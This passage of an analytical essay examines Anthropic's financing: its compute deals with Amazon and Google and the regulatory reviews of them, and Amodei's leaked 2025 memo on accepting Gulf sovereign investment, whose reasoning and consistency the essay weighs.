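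Anthropic defends these deals by saying it needs the computing power. When it announced its $65 billion round in May 2026, it said the money would help "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude". Few companies can supply computing on that scale, and most of them compete with Anthropic. Selling them non-voting shares lets Anthropic get the chips without giving its suppliers any power over the board.

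Anthropic also buys from several suppliers. It uses chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its computing commitments came to $895.4 billion in early November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The minimum payments to Amazon and Google are about a quarter of that. EconoTimes reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions that must first be met.

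Even without a vote, the cloud companies can put pressure on Anthropic as its suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors "in which they have invested". They also sell Claude through their marketplaces, which provided 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. They take a fee on those sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices while selling rival models to the same customers. Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

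Amazon and Google would also lose money by hurting Anthropic. At the offer price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost Amazon $16 billion, more than the $11 billion a year that Anthropic must pay it on average. That makes outright sabotage unlikely. But in smaller conflicts, such as who gets scarce chips first, Amazon could gain more from its own business than it lost on its shares.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed both relationships before the largest deals. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' combined market share were too small. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously, so that decision is little guide to whether the partnership would qualify now. In November 2024 the authority closed its review of Google's partnership after finding that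 Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had received some combination of consultation, control and exclusivity rights along with their financial stakes, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' services. Such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who had opened the inquiry as the commission's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg.

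Contracts like these can also affect safety decisions by making a long delay expensive, even if Amazon and Google have no vote. If Anthropic's sales fell because it delayed a model that seemed dangerous, it might miss the revenue targets for Google's remaining $10 billion or so, although after the listing it had enough cash to manage without that money. The minimum payments would be a bigger problem, because Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google an average of more than $27 billion a year. Its entire revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion.

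## The 2025 memo on taking money from Gulf states

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that democracies need to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". The passage, which Kurko (2025) quotes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, gives two reasons: authoritarian states might otherwise overpower democracies, and they might abuse the people under their rule. It concerns who controls the technology, and does not address whether an AI company in a democracy may take an authoritarian state's money.

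Anthropic had faced a similar question in March 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares. CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi buyers. According to The Block, CNBC's sources were unnamed, and one said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The founders weren't running the sale but had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

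Anthropic refused a Saudi shareholder. News reports usually describe this as refusing Saudi money, although the money would have gone to FTX's creditors. Anthropic lost very little by refusing because other buyers were waiting. It did not exclude the whole Gulf, since an Abu Dhabi investor linked to the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala bought the largest block of shares in the same sale. It is unclear why a Saudi owner was a national security problem but not an Emirati one.

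### The message to staff

On 20 July 2025, Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, which is publicly known only through press reports.

Amodei's main reason for taking Gulf money was the amount available. He put the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", more than Anthropic's valuation at its latest funding round. Without it, he wrote, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it", he told staff. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

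The American Bazaar quotes Amodei as wanting only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", with no data centres in the region. He wrote that AI will probably be the most powerful technology in the world, and that Gulf governments could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He was happy to sell Claude there if Anthropic enforced its acceptable-use rules, and thought it could improve health and help economic development.

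Amodei blamed competition for the choice Anthropic faced. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had accompanied President Trump to the Middle East in May 2025, and OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project had Emirati backing. Kurko quotes Amodei describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He told staff that collective attempts to prevent this had failed, so Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

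### What Gulf funds bought

The first Gulf investment came within weeks, in September 2025, when Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in its Series F round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024, took a larger role in February 2026, when Anthropic named it as a co-lead of Series G.

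| Round | QIA | MGX | Gulf money disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025, $13 billion | Significant investor | Not named | No amount |
| Series G, February 2026, $30 billion | Significant investor | Co-lead | No amount |
| Series H, May 2026, $65 billion | Not named | Significant investor | No amount |

Neither fund has said what it paid in these rounds. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that the size of Qatar's first stake was undisclosed, and QIA (2026) gave no figure when it announced that it had increased its investment. Two days before the Series G announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". That would be at most about 3% of the round.

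MGX also bought shares in the November 2026 listing. Its spokesperson said its whole stake had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17 (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). That stake probably makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic investors (界面, 2026, *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元*).

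A few hundred million dollars invested in February cannot explain a gain that large. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued afterwards, a dollar invested in Series G was worth at most about four dollars at that close. An investment of under $1 billion would have gained less than $3 billion, and MGX would have had to invest at least $6.7 billion to gain $20 billion from that round alone. Its later purchases are unlikely to account for the rest, because shares bought in May had risen by only about 70% and those bought in the listing by 17%. Either MGX invested much more in February than Bloomberg expected, or much of the gain came from shares it already owned.

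MGX already owned part of Anthropic before Amodei's message. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026) dates an earlier MGX investment to 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), which called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic "had previously ignored". They could both be right if MGX's early stake came through Mubadala from the FTX sale, since Anthropic received nothing from that sale, but this is a guess.

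Investors paid $108 billion for shares in the three private rounds after the message. They paid another $93.5 billion in the listing, including the extra shares the banks had an option to sell, and $26 billion in the private sale alongside it. Nobody has disclosed how much of the total, roughly $228 billion, came from Gulf states. Their share could be below 1% or several times that.

### The argument in steps

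Amodei's reasoning, as the press reports give it, comes to this:

1. Anthropic should stay at the frontier, for the reasons he has given since 2021.
2. Staying there would be substantially harder without Gulf capital.
3. A purely financial stake would give Gulf governments profits but not control of Anthropic or its technology.
4. Enriching those governments is a real cost, but a smaller one than falling behind.
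5. Anthropic should therefore take as much Gulf money as it can get without agreeing to other demands.

Anyone who rejects the first premise need not consider the others, but for those who accept it, the argument depends mostly on the second and third.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

In July 2025 there was a reasonable case that Anthropic needed money from the Gulf states. Its last round had raised $3.5 billion, its revenue did not cover its computing costs, and OpenAI had access to much larger sums. But The American Bazaar noted at the time that there was already talk of a new round valuing Anthropic at more than $100 billion, so other investors were plainly interested.

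Anthropic's need for Gulf money looks weaker in hindsight. American investment firms and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led the next three rounds. Those rounds raised more than Amodei's low estimate for the entire Middle East. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Even if Gulf funds had supplied $20 billion of that, Anthropic would have had more than $110 billion without them.

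Amodei could reply that he claimed only that it would be harder without Gulf money, and that he could not have known how fast revenue would grow. An extra bidder can also help a company get a better price for its shares, even if the round would have filled anyway. And Anthropic's computing commitments were still about six times its cash. These are fair points about the 2025 decision, but they explain less well why MGX took a leading role in February 2026, when Anthropic was attracting $30 billion in a single round. If Anthropic compromised out of necessity, one would expect it to compromise less as the need faded.

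### Does a passive stake give a state influence?

The Gulf funds' investment gives them almost no formal power. A $20 billion gain implies that MGX owned somewhat more than 1% of Anthropic. Since the listing, no outside shareholder has been able to outvote the founders or elect the Trust's directors. None of the three funding announcements mentions a board seat for either Gulf fund.

Amodei was worried about less formal influence. An investor that might join the next round has "some soft power", he wrote, which makes its requests "a bit harder to resist". He also feared that Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments "without agreeing to some of these other things". He proposed to see how much it could raise without agreeing, "and then hold firm if they ask".

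The memo describes the problem candidly but offers little protection against it. The protection depends on the resolve of executives who want the money, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the terms. The funds have also invested repeatedly, which is the kind of behavior that creates soft power. QIA invested twice in five months and describes itself as a source of "patient capital" through many stages of a company's growth. MGX invested in two private rounds and then in the listing.

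MGX is also hard to treat as an ordinary financial investor. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). A national security adviser has reasons to care about frontier AI beyond the return on the shares. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and in SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic.

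Still, MGX's spread of investments suggests that it wants a share of every leading developer, and such a fund can't easily threaten to walk away from one of them. The three funding announcements also show no sign of a concession on data centres. None mentions a site in the Gulf, and the new computing deals that Anthropic listed in May 2026 were all with American companies. Since going public, Anthropic has also been able to raise money from the public, so the promise of future investment from Abu Dhabi or Doha should matter less than it did in 2025.

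Amodei's distinction between money and data centres is the most persuasive part of his argument. A government with a large data centre on its territory could seize the chips, or threaten to, and use them to run AI for its own purposes, whereas owning shares in an AI company doesn't give it that power. But the profits from those shares can be spent on chips. MGX and its partners have bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it, and MGX plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI company Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance. Those sites are outside the Gulf, so they give the UAE a growing stake in the infrastructure AI depends on without the physical control that Amodei feared. If MGX sells its Anthropic shares, it will have billions more to spend on such infrastructure.

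### Does the decision contradict the earlier position?

Several journalists criticized Amodei's position in the memo. Kurko called it an "about-face". Futurism's Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup...*, accused Amodei of setting his conscience aside for money, and pointed to the UAE's record of detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers. Amodei had expected such coverage, telling staff that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy" and were "very stupid" about substantive issues.

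Amodei's remark about collective failure is a better reply to the charge of hypocrisy than the insult, which doesn't answer it. A person can want a rule that binds every company and still decline to follow it alone once the others have refused. Someone who favours higher taxes is not a hypocrite for paying only what they owe. Anthropic reasons the same way about slowing down AI development, and its rivals can use the same argument in both cases. Amodei's limits on data centres therefore matter, because he said Anthropic would keep that part of the rule even if its rivals did not.

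The decision is fairly easy to reconcile with the 2024 essay on one point, because democracies can still set the terms on which AI is introduced if a fund gets only profits. It is harder to reconcile with the essay's other concern, human rights inside authoritarian countries, because it makes their rulers richer. Amodei conceded that this was a real downside.

The Saudi refusal is harder to explain. FTX's Anthropic shares had no vote, so a Saudi buyer might well have held the kind of passive stake that Amodei later considered acceptable, yet Anthropic reportedly refused to have one on national security grounds. Saudi Arabia may have been a special case, since the 2025 message concerned the UAE and Qatar, and Anthropic named no Saudi fund among its significant investors in the three rounds that followed. But Amodei's own warning about military dominance applied to Gulf governments generally.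 A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had little to lose by refusing in 2024 and seemed to have much more to lose in 2025. That would make the change understandable, but the refusal would then be no evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for the principle.

Amodei has continued to present the contest over AI as one between democracies and autocracies. In February 2026, about two weeks after the Series G announcement, he told CBS News that the United States had to defend itself from "autocratic adversaries", naming China and Russia, according to Fortune (2026). The term "adversaries" need not include Gulf monarchies that are friendly to Washington. If it excludes them, taking Emirati and Qatari money is much less of a problem, although in 2025 Amodei thought those governments too dangerous to be trusted with data centres.
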